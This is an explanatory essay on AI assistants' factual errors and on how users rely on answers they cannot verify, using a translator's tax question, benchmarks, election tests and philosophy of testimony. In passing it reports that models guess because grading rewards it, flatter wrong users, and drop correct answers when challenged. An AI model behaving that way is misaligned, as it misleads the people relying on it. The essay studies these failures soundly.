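# Relying on AI answers that the user cannot fully check

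## Factual errors in AI answers and why users often cannot check them

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer factual questions on almost any subject within seconds, but some of their answers are wrong. Many users know this and still ask for facts they have no practical way to check, because an answer that is usually right can be better than what they would have had without it.

Suppose a translator in Portugal has just found her first client in Canada and wants to know whether the client must withhold tax from her fee, at what rate, and whether a form would lower it. A tax adviser would charge more than the job pays. An AI assistant gives her four paragraphs that name a treaty, a rate, a form and a deadline. The answer helps her because she now knows what to ask the client. But if the rate is out of date, or the form is meant for companies, nothing in the text will look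 wrong to her.

Each item in that answer is a factual claim, a statement that is either true or false, and each can be wrong independently of the others. An error of this kind is usually called a hallucination, which is a plausible statement from a model that is false or unsupported by the source it should be based on. The model produces the wrong rate and the right one by the same process, so the word is a little misleading in suggesting a malfunction. Neither involves any intention to deceive.

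### How a model comes to state something false

*Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of words. Developers train the model on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, until it predicts the next word well. When a user asks a question, the model assigns a probability to every word that could begin the answer. It adds one of the likely words and repeats the calculation with that word included, a few hundred times for a full answer.

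The model does not look up the rate in a tax table at any point in that loop. If thousands of training documents gave the same rate for the same treaty, nearly all of the probability falls on that number, and the claim comes out true. If only a handful of documents covered the treaty, the probability spreads over several numbers that would fit the sentence (10, 15, 25 percent), and the model still produces one of them. The surrounding prose stays fluent because the training text was full of tax guidance, whose grammar and tone are easy to predict, so a false sentence can read just as well as a true one. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, called such systems "plausibility engines" in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*.

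Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models guess instead of saying they don't know partly because of how developers train and grade them. Many tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" earns the same as a mistake. If a model has a 20 percent chance of being right, a guess earns 0.2 points on average, while declining to answer earns zero. Guessing scores higher on average whenever the model has any chance of being right, so a developer who keeps the version with the best score will keep one that guesses.

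The remedy is to change the grading so that wrong answers lose points. Suppose a right answer scores one point, a wrong answer loses *k* points, and declining to answer scores zero. A guess with probability *p* of being right then scores *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). The size of the penalty therefore determines how sure a model should be before it answers. It should be more than 50 percent sure if the penalty is one point, and more than 75 percent sure if the penalty is three.

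Better grading can teach a model to decline when its probability is spread thinly over many candidate answers. It helps much less when most of the probability is on one wrong answer, for instance because most of the training documents predate a change in the law. The model's confidence would then exceed any reasonable threshold for answering, so it would give the wrong answer instead of declining.

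Some graders have begun to give models credit for not hallucinating. In October 2026, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gave its factual-knowledge test 15 percent of the weight in its Intelligence Index, a composite score that ranks models. Accuracy accounts for 10 of those percentage points and not hallucinating for the other 5.

### What web search fixes and what it leaves

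Most assistants can now look things up. In retrieval-augmented generation, as Sadeddine and colleagues describe it, the system finds documents that match the question, adds them to the user's prompt and instructs the model to write its answer from them. This is a large improvement for the translator, because the prompt may now contain the text of the treaty, including any amendment too recent for the training data, and the answer can include a link she can open.

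The retrieved page may be wrong, though. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a Washington Post test in which six popular chatbots produced more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every US county. The chatbots often made errors because they cited websites with incorrect information, which also appeared to be partly AI-generated. ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that did not exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office.

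An AI answer can also misreport a good page. Sadeddine and colleagues note that a model may attribute to a source something that is not in it, or make up the source. States United's *AI and Elections* mentions an early 2026 study for The New York Times, which found that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, frequently gave answers that the cited pages did not support. Models still invent some content even when they only have to summarise a document supplied to them. Voss gives rates of 7 percent for GPT-5.4 and 3.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from a leaderboard that the company Vectara updated in July 2026.

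The errors that remain when assistants retrieve sources also tend to be subtler. Sam Illingworth, a researcher who writes about AI, says that assistants used to give him references that did not exist but have largely stopped. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (2026), he writes that he now gets real sources with summaries that go beyond them, presenting a correlation as a cause. He cites a 2025 comparison of 4,900 AI summaries with the original scientific texts. In one part of it, summaries from three models were nearly five times as likely as experts' summaries of the same medical articles to contain broad generalisations. A link to a real paper helps users catch this kind of error only if they read the paper.

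### Error rates in late 2026

Published "hallucination rates" are easy to misread because knowing a lot and declining to answer when one doesn't know are separate abilities. AA-Omniscience, the factual-knowledge test that Artificial Analysis runs, measures both with questions on business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model gets right. The hallucination rate is the share of the questions it did not get right that it answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. The net score runs from −100 to 100, adding a point for each right answer and subtracting one for each wrong answer, which is the penalty of *k* = 1 described above.

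According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on accuracy with 79 percent and on net score with 67. The gap between the two means that it answered about 12 percent of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21 percent it missed. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra comes second on accuracy, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts its hallucination rate at 59 percent and that of the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol at 55 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a far lower rate of 4 percent.

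| Model (November 2026) | Right answers, of all questions | Wrong answers, of questions missed | Wrong answers, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | below 79% | 59% | at least 12% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | below 79% | 55% | at least 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | at least 45% | 4% | at most about 2% |

The last column is calculated from the other figures. Voss reported that the Gemini model hallucinates "4.2% of the time", mistaking a share of the missed questions for a share of all questions. Carbon does better than that, but only by leaving up to half of the questions without a full answer.

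The translator would most like to know how often a definite answer is right. Going by the figures, this is about 87 percent of the time for Fable 5.2 and at least 95 percent for Carbon, although Fable may well answer more questions correctly overall. If she can't spot a wrong rate herself, Carbon has an advantage, because when Carbon doesn't give an answer, she knows to pay the adviser. Someone who only wants a general idea and will check the details later may do better with Fable.

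Everyday questions should produce fewer errors than these numbers show, because the benchmark's makers pick hard questions and version 1.1 dropped the ones that most models already got right. Dropping those questions also makes the year's progress look smaller than it was. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that frontier models had net scores only slightly above zero, with barely more right answers than wrong ones. Answer keys also contain mistakes. Jais Team (2026), in *Jais 3*, audited 15 sets of Arabic test questions and removed 5.3 percent of the items as flawed. One key still listed NATO as having 15 members, although it now has 32.

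Tests closer to the translator's question produced similar results for slightly older models. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, compared ten large models on tax questions, and scores ranged from 82.8 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 88.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. On a separate factuality test, Sonnet 5 scored 59.8 percent, the lowest of the ten. The comparison comes from Thomson Reuters, which included its own models, but that does not easily explain the gap between the two tests. An average score is also a poor guide to whether the answer to a particular question is correct.

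### Voting rules as a test case

Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describe a test that took its questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, which, unlike exam questions, use searchers' exact wording. Before the US midterm elections, the nonprofit put these questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. By late October it had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races.

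In an October sample, 13.9 percent of the answers about voting logistics contained at least one inaccurate or outdated fact, and 5.9 percent could have led a voter to make a mistake that mattered, such as missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day. More than half of the faulty answers would therefore probably have done no harm. Claude's voting answers were inaccurate or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

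Some of the companies had taken steps to prevent such errors. OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT would display voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works when Americans ask about registration or polling places. Anthropic had advertised a partnership to supply Claude with trusted election information. Schaul and Duncan report that neither arrangement kept significant errors out of the Washington Post's voter guides.

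Other election tests found more errors. Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, reported on a study that found nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated, which is a looser standard than counting only wrong answers. Democracy Works' *Democracy's AI-Fueled Information Challenge* cites a study done before Scotland's May 2026 election in which chatbots got 34 percent of questions wrong, confusing candidates and giving the wrong date for the vote. Democracy Works supplies voting data, so it has an interest in concluding that assistants need such data.

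Voting information is difficult for language models to get right. States United points out that registration deadlines, postal-ballot procedures and polling places in the US vary by state, county and precinct, and change with every election. Training data will contain several years' versions of the same rule, each of which was once correct. Foreign tax rates, visa requirements and benefit thresholds pose much the same problem.

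### Invented software packages

AI models that improve on one kind of factual claim may not improve on another. Programmers use packages, which are ready-made code that they install by name from public registries, and AI coding assistants sometimes name packages that do not exist. Spracklen and colleagues measured this in models from 2023 and 2024. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) tested five newer models with the same prompts in April 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2.

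The five models invented between 3.6 percent (Haiku 4.5) and 5.0 percent (GPT-5.4-mini) of the package names in their answers. The commercial models in the earlier study averaged 5.2 percent, and the best of them, GPT-4 Turbo, invented 3.6 percent, so the rate for commercial models barely changed in two years. Open models improved, from an average of 21.7 percent in the earlier study to 4.8 percent for DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the new set. All five models date from October 2025 to March 2026, and some are small or ran with little reasoning, so the result does not show how Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would perform.

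The study also shows that checking whether a software package exists can mislead, even though a registry either lists a name or does not. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper relied on old package lists and counted some real names as invented. Checking against the live registries lowered every model's rate of invented names by about a fifth. A programmer can make the opposite mistake, because an attacker can register a name that models tend to invent and fill the package with malware. A search for the name then finds it. This is still rare. Outsiders registered about 1 percent of the invented names within six months, but at least 23 names that the models suggested had at some point hosted malware. A careful programmer could therefore check a name against the registry, a source independent of the AI's answer, and still install malware.

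### Four reasons for not checking

Most claims in AI answers never get even that much scrutiny. The reasons differ, and they leave the user in quite different positions.

Sometimes no source exists. The translator might ask how long small Canadian firms usually take to pay a foreign freelancer. Perhaps nobody has ever collected the figures, but the assistant can still answer "30 to 45 days", and she will have nothing to check that number against. The problem is nearly as bad when every page on the subject copies from the others, or when AI wrote the pages, as seems to have happened with some of the sites behind the Washington Post's faulty voter guides. Those pages can agree with each other without providing any independent evidence.

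In other cases the source is public but the user lacks the expertise to use it. Tax treaties are free to read online, but to apply one, the translator would have to know whether her fee counts as business profits or something else, which is what she needed help with. Language alone can also be enough of a barrier. In the voting test, Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner found that when the questions were in Spanish, only 15 percent of the links to official sources led to a page in Spanish.

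Sometimes the user can check an answer, but doing so would take more time than the answer is worth. Illingworth estimates that it takes about two minutes to open a source and confirm a figure, and perhaps ten to read around it. A four-paragraph answer that arrived in seconds can easily contain a dozen factual claims, so checking them all would take 24 minutes at the quicker rate and two hours at the slower one. When people complain about this, Illingworth asks whether their reputation isn't worth the time. It surely is for a researcher about to publish a number, but someone who wonders over dinner which year a film came out can sensibly leave the claim unchecked.

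Finally, the user may not suspect that a claim is wrong. In April 2026 Illingworth asked Claude to summarise one of his own papers, and the summary included the claim that poetry boosts memory by 27 percent. The paper was a study of poetry workshops with two community groups. It was not about memory, and the 27 percent figure appears nowhere in it. The summary was well written, and Illingworth thinks a precise number makes a sentence feel as though somebody has already checked it. He says he could not have spotted the error from the summary alone if someone else had written the paper.

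Better models may make this last problem worse, since people who rarely see errors stop looking for them. Illingworth and Axios both raise this concern, but neither measures the effect. With the other three problems, users know the answer is unconfirmed and can still take precautions. For example, a translator who knows she has not confirmed the tax rate can set aside part of her fee until she hears from the client. She has no reason to do so if she never doubted the rate.

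## Trust, reliance, doubt and checking told apart

Suppose the translator invoices her client using the assistant's tax rate, though she half suspects it is wrong. She is relying on the answer without really trusting it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, drew this distinction for machines such as autopilots and factory controllers, and research on AI advice has largely kept it. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, which with an AI assistant means letting an answer settle what one believes or does.

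Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance", and they describe several steps between the two. What people know about a machine shapes their beliefs about it, those beliefs produce an attitude, the attitude leads to an intention, and the intention becomes an action if circumstances allow. An operator who trusts an automatic controller may still have no time to switch it on, or may find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Operators' confidence in their own skill also affects whether they rely on the controller.

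Too much and too little reliance can both do damage. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* kept relying on a faulty navigation system while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Some paper-mill operators, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Overreliance on AI answers means accepting wrong ones, and underreliance means rejecting right ones.

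People can have good reasons to rely on something they distrust. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a customer who does not trust a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. The translator is in the same position if her only alternative is to guess. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system that gave it.

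Asking people how much they rely on an AI system is therefore a rough way to find out how much they actually do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported more reliance did follow the AI's recommendations more often, but the correlation was only 0.43, so their questionnaire scores accounted for 18 percent of the variation in behaviour. In an older experiment mentioned by Lee and See, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation surprisingly noticed more of its failures than those who scored low, 53 percent compared with 19 percent.

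Philosophers usually take trust to involve more than expecting success. Annette Baier wrote in 1986 that trusting "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed", a line quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*. People who rely on an alarm clock are disappointed when it fails, but not betrayed. Baier explains that trusting people means counting on their goodwill, which a clock doesn't have. Critics reply that we often trust strangers without assuming that they wish us well, and that a con artist can count on a victim's goodwill without trusting the victim.

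Katherine Hawley's account of trust replaces the goodwill in Baier's account with commitment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* recounts her example of someone who regularly eats the leftovers of a colleague who brings too much lunch. This person relies on the colleague but has no right to feel betrayed on a day without leftovers, because the colleague never committed to providing any.

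On either account, an AI model probably belongs with the alarm clock, although users might reasonably feel let down by the company that sells it. Studies of AI advice mostly avoid the issue by using "trust" in Lee and See's thinner sense. Another philosopher, Richard Holton, argues that relying on something happening only requires planning on it, which a person can do while doubting that it will happen. This point matters more for the translator.

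### Skepticism, verification and reliance

Doubting an answer is also different from checking it. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed research relevant to the chatbots that companies, hospitals and other organisations offer to the public. They define skepticism as recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking, and verification as comparing it with at least one other source. Reliance is whether the answer affects the user's decision.

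A user may doubt an answer for reasons specific to it, for example because it contradicts something they know, or because they know that certain kinds of content, such as numbers or citations, are prone to error. Checking can fail even when the user makes a serious attempt. For example, a programmer may look up a package name that the AI invented and find it in the registry because an attacker has registered it.

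The translator could therefore end up using a wrong tax rate in three ways. She may never have doubted it. She may have doubted it but decided that reading the treaty would take too long. Or she may have checked it on a website with the same outdated rate, which would probably leave her more confident. The invoice would look the same in each case, but she would need a reason to doubt the rate in the first, a quicker way to check it in the second, and a better source in the third.

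Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, saw signs of doubt in some users who still accepted flawed answers. They gave 77 people an assistant based on GPT-4 and planted errors in its answers. One task was to rank 15 items by usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert. Recordings of mouse and keyboard activity showed a small group of users pausing for a long time, then typing and deleting text in the chat window, which the researchers interpreted as hesitation. These users asked follow-up questions but still adopted the assistant's ranking.

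The follow-up questions could not have helped much, because Liu and colleagues had told the assistant to defend its errors with plausible reasons. Ordinary assistants have no such instruction, but Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu report in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* that when a user asked language models whether they were sure of a correct answer, the models often apologised and gave a wrong one. To verify an answer, the user needs something other than the answer itself and the assistant that produced it.

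Researchers know much less about doubt and checking than about reliance. All 18 studies in a table by Blanchard and colleagues examine reliance. Six also examine verification, two also examine skepticism, and the other ten examine reliance alone. When a label or warning reduces the use of wrong answers, researchers therefore tend to infer that people doubted or checked more, without having observed either. That inference is risky, because Spearing and colleagues, one of the teams in the review, made people more skeptical of AI in general without reducing the influence of specific false claims.

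### How researchers measure appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found that ten of the 22 studies they reviewed measured it in roughly this way, by counting how often people did each. But some of the agreement counted this way is coincidence. If a person already had the right answer and the AI gave the same one, her accepting it is not evidence of how well she judges the AI.

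Schemmer and colleagues deal with this by having people answer each question alone, then see the AI's advice, then answer again. They set aside the cases where the first answer and the advice agree, and calculate two ratios from the rest:

- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the advice.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept the first answer.

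Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right on half of them. Among participants who saw the AI's verdicts without any explanation, relative AI reliance was 30 percent and relative self-reliance was 72 percent. A person who always chose correctly would score 100 percent on both.

People in the study by Schemmer and colleagues mostly stuck with their first answer, whether or not it was right. They switched from a wrong answer to right advice 30 percent of the time, and from a right answer to wrong advice 28 percent of the time, which gives a self-reliance of 72 percent. Schemmer and colleagues take the 72 percent as a sign that people were good at recognising wrong advice, but the similar rates of switching suggest that they were not. Their accuracy was 55.5 percent before the advice and 53.9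 percent after it.

Reporting only one ratio can also make a change look better than it is. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people more likely to take good advice (higher relative AI reliance) but also more likely to take bad advice (lower relative self-reliance).

### Relying too much, or at the wrong times

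Both ratios grade a decision by its outcome, which can penalise a sensible choice. Passi and colleagues quote an example from Fok and Weld in which a person is right 60 percent of the time and an AI is right 99.999 percent of the time. If the person is unsure, accepting the AI's answer is a good decision even on the rare occasion when the answer is wrong. Fok and Weld call this a strategy-graded view of reliance, as opposed to an outcome-graded one.

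Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure reliance by comparing a person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case, the person's own answer and the AI's, and picks whichever answer has the better expected result. They divide the person's shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions.

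Translation can serve as an example because the translator has answers of her own. Suppose she and the assistant disagree about 100 terms, and exactly one of them is right each time. The assistant is right on 90 percent of the 50 engineering terms but only 30 percent of the 50 colloquial expressions. She would get 60 right answers on average by always following the assistant, and 40 by always following her own judgement. The ideal decision-maker would follow the assistant on the engineering terms and the translator on the colloquial ones, and would average 80. Choosing well can therefore add up to 20 right answers compared with always following the assistant.

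In fact she follows the assistant 60 times, on 40 of the engineering terms and 20 of the colloquial ones, and gets 64 right. If she had followed it equally often but on the best occasions, meaning all 50 engineering terms and 10 colloquial ones, she would have got 76. Her shortfall of 16 answers then splits as follows:

| | Calculation | Answers lost | Share of the possible gain of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
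| Reliance loss | 80 − 76 | 4 | 20% |
| Discrimination loss | 76 − 64 | 12 | 60% |

Telling her to use the assistant less would recover at most the four answers. To recover the other twelve, she would have to learn which kind of term it gets wrong.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered multiple-choice questions from the American law-school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations caused overreliance. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the reduction came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

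The main calculation probably overstates that loss, because it uses the same data to estimate the ideal decision-maker's choices and to score them, which gives the ideal some benefit of hindsight. Guo and colleagues report that their conclusions held under a more cautious estimate. They also reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, where the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker would have done little better than someone who always followed it.

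### Users without an answer of their own

These methods assume that the user has a first answer. Guo and colleagues state this assumption, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people decide for themselves before showing them the advice. The translator can give a first answer for engineering terms but not for the Canadian withholding rate. If a researcher made her name a rate first, she would have to guess, and the experiment would measure how firmly she held on to that guess.

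The ratios don't work if she has no first answer. Counting a blank as a wrong answer would turn relative AI reliance into the share of the AI's right answers that she accepts, which is still useful. But relative self-reliance would be zero divided by zero, since she never starts out right. Neither ratio would include the worst case for her, which is accepting a wrong rate because she had no idea what the rate was. Raees and Papangelis show how different measures classify each combination of first answer, advice and final answer. When all three are wrong, the simpler measure records overreliance, while Schemmer and colleagues' method leaves the case out.

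Having even a rough idea beforehand may help. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, some participants who kept most of the planted errors out of their work said they had an outline in mind before they turned to the assistant. They may also have been more careful or better informed, so the outline may not be what protected them. Still, their accounts suggest that results from people who have their own answers may not apply to people who don't.

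A researcher who knows which answers were right can still count the answers that someone in the translator's position accepts and rejects. Rejecting an answer here means leaving it unused and asking the client, paying an adviser or going without, rather than preferring her own answer.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose she puts 100 questions to an assistant and 85 of the answers are right, which is close to Claude Fable 5.2's rate when it gives a definite answer to Artificial Analysis' hard questions. She accepts 90 of the answers and rejects 10:

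| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Rejected | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Her acceptance rate of 90 percent was close to the assistant's accuracy of 85 percent, but she accepted 67 percent of the wrong answers as well as 94 percent of the right ones. Half of the answers she rejected were right. If she had accepted 90 answers at random, 13 or 14 of them would have been wrong instead of 10, so her judgement kept out only three or four more errors than chance would have.

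Calibration is the match between how confident someone is and how often the answers are right. Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. If 85 percent of the answers are right, someone who feels 85 percent sure of each one is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Lee and See make a similar distinction between the calibration of trust and its resolution, which is how much trust changes when a machine's capability changes. They add specificity, which is whether someone trusts particular functions or the machine as a whole. A translator with specific trust would believe the assistant about engineering terms but be wary of it on colloquial ones.

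Better calibration does not always bring better discrimination. If the translator learned that the assistant is right 85 percent of the time, she might accept 85 answers instead of 90. But if she chose the five to drop at random, four or five of them would probably be right. People can also accept more answers without getting better at spotting errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points, with no evidence that they helped people tell correct from incorrect advice.

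How well a user can tell right answers from wrong ones depends partly on the kind of errors the assistant makes. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, from random ones, which have no identifiable pattern. If all the assistant's errors were random and the translator could not check anything, she would do best to always use whichever was right more often, the assistant or her alternative. Choosing which answers to accept would help her only if the errors had a pattern, for example if they were concentrated in answers about recently changed rules.

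## Whether it is reasonable to believe a source one cannot check

Most of what anyone believes about medicine, physics or tax law comes from people whose evidence they have never seen. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists such beliefs of his own, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He could investigate any one of them, but not all. He suspects he could never follow the evidence for relativity, because he lacks the mathematical ability.

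Hardwig argues that it can be rational to believe a source one cannot check. A patient can have good reasons to think that her doctor has good reasons for a diagnosis, even if she would not understand them. If she insisted on working everything out for herself, her beliefs would be cruder and less reliable. Researchers depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics article with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

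It doesn't follow that the translator may believe her AI assistant. The patient knows that doctors train for years and examine people before diagnosing them, and nothing quite like that is true of a language model. The case for believing an assistant has to rely more on how often it is right:

1. The assistant is right at a known rate on questions of a certain kind.
2. This question is of that kind.
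3. Nothing suggests that this answer is an exception.
4. So the user may believe the answer to about that degree, and act on it where the stakes allow.

The same reasoning works well for simple instruments. Suppose a thermometer shows the wrong temperature one day in ten, and its owner knows this but can't tell which days. If it shows 5 degrees this morning, she can be about 90 percent sure the reading is correct. She doesn't need a second thermometer or any idea of how the first one works. With an AI assistant, each of the three premises is harder to establish.

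### How a user could know the error rate

Some philosophers would say that the translator doesn't need to know a rate. Tyler Burge holds that people may accept what they are told unless they have stronger reasons not to. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, shows how easily such reasons can arise. In his example, a person sits in a parked car with closed eyes while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. The listener has some reason to believe the descriptions until they open their eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. People who know that AI assistants make things up are in a similar position, so they need some evidence of how reliable the assistant is.

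Goldman asks how a novice could decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He is partly replying to Hardwig, who had described a layperson's trust in experts as blind. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might have: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and track records.

Novices have difficulty using even human experts' arguments, because it takes expertise to assess many of the premises. Goldman thinks a novice can still learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, the best explanation may be that the first knows more. He is more doubtful about quick, smooth delivery, since a well-coached witness can have that too. Fluency is even weaker evidence in a language model, whose false sentences read as well as its true ones. According to research cited in *Epistemic Warrant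 for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026), a model's stated reasons may not be the ones behind its answer.

Agreement only helps if the sources are at least partly independent. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so that a thousand of them provide no more evidence than the guru alone. He shows this with Bayes' rule, in which the weight of evidence depends on how much likelier it is if a claim H is true than if H is false. When sources X and Y both assert H, this ratio is the product of two factors:

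P(X, Y | H) / P(X, Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)]

Suppose the translator thinks a tax rate is as likely to be right as wrong, and X is nine times as likely to state that rate if it is right as if it is wrong. After hearing it from X, she should be 90 percent sure. If Y is equally reliable and independent of X, hearing the same rate from Y multiplies the odds by nine again, and she should be almost 99 percent sure. If Y copies X, the odds don't change and she should stay at 90 percent. Likewise, a website that took its figure from another website adds no further evidence, and different AI models may share errors because they learned from much of the same text.

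A model's test scores are the closest thing it has to credentials. Goldman treats a degree as a sign that established experts found someone competent. People who pass a tax exam can usually also do related tasks that the exam didn't cover, but it is less safe to assume this of a model. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, came first on Thomson Reuters' tax questions but last on the factuality test. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues more generally that high accuracy does not make an AI system an expert. Human experts' credentials can mislead too, and Goldman cites Robyn Dawes's critique of how little real expertise lies behind the credentials of mental health professionals.

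Bias is often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. A language model doesn't earn more if the translator withholds 15 percent instead of 10. But *Lighthouse* (2026), which describes a digital assistant for civil rights archives, notes that chatbots tend to agree with users who are wrong. Researchers often attribute this to the human feedback used in training. The translator can allow for it by asking for the rate without mentioning the figure she expects.

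Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Novices can use them because some statements that only experts can assess today will be easy for anyone to assess later. His example is a prediction that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Hardly anyone could confirm it in 2000, but on the day anyone in the city will be able to see whether it was right. Likewise, the translator eventually finds out whether a form exists and whether the client's accountant accepts her rate.

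In one respect, track records work better for AI models than for people. A testing firm can put thousands of questions to a model and publish the results, whereas a juror can't look up how often an expert witness has been right. The translator's own record of the model's answers will be much smaller. If she has learned the outcome of 20 answers and 18 were right, the model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 97 percent. She will never learn of some errors, such as a rate slightly too high that nobody questions. And by the time she has a decent record, the developer may have replaced the model.

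A source can be right every time a user checks it and still be unreliable on other questions. In Bertrand Russell's example, someone looks at a stopped clock just when it happens to show the right time. Suppose it stopped at three, and she only looks at it when she has tea at three. It will be right every time she looks, but she will learn nothing about whether she can trust it at five. A user who tests an assistant on famous dates and capital cities, because those are the answers she knows, could make much the same mistake.

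### Which kind of question it is

Every question belongs to many kinds, and an assistant can have a different success rate on each. The translator's question is about tax, Canada, a treaty, and a rule that may have changed since the model was trained. If she uses Sonnet 5, she has to decide whether to go by its tax score or its much lower factuality score. Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem.

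One well-known answer, from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. This would favour the tax score over a general one. But the narrower the class, the fewer results there are. Probably nobody has measured how often Sonnet 5 is right about Canadian withholding on the fees of Portuguese translators, and a test of five such questions would be very weak evidence of its accuracy.

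The thermometer has the same problem. If it is wrong one day in ten over the year, it could be wrong one day in five in winter and never in summer. An owner who knows only the yearly figure can reasonably be 90 percent sure of the reading every morning, but she will be too confident all winter.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we may treat a factor we know nothing about as irrelevant until we have a reason to think otherwise. On this view, the translator could apply the general tax score to her treaty question, even though nobody has measured whether such questions differ from the rest. Goldman rejected the suggestion for experts who agree with each other, because people in the same field share influences so often that a novice has reason to suspect these experts do too. The translator has a similar reason for caution, because language models are known to be weak on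 rules that change, as the errors about voting deadlines showed. She should therefore be less sure of a treaty rate than the tax score alone would justify, although she can't say by how much.

She can also find out whether the answer depends on details she left out. Vardi and Sedoc developed a way to test this when a model recommends one of two options. They repeat the question, reword it, make the situation more specific, and then move to related situations. If the model's choice stays the same when the question is reworded but changes in some of the more specific cases, they count it as having only conditional support. They tried this on 100 choices, and people tended to agree more with each other about the choices that held up better.

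The test is meant for advice that may have no right answer, and a model could repeat a wrong tax rate however the question is reworded. But the translator can still add details to her question, as the test does. If the rate changes when she mentions that she does all of the work in Portugal, the original answer was about freelancers in general, and the model's success rate on general questions is little evidence of whether it is right about her case.

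### Signs that an answer is an exception

People who know a subject can often tell when an answer is wrong. Suppose the owner of the thermometer lives in a city where January temperatures are always between 0 and 10 degrees, with every whole number equally likely. When the thermometer fails, it shows a random whole number between −20 and 40. If it shows 35 in January, she knows that it has failed. If it shows 5, she can be 98 percent sure that it is working, because most failures would have produced a number outside the city's range. A visitor who knows nothing about the climate can be only 90 percent sure that it is working, whichever of the two numbers it shows.

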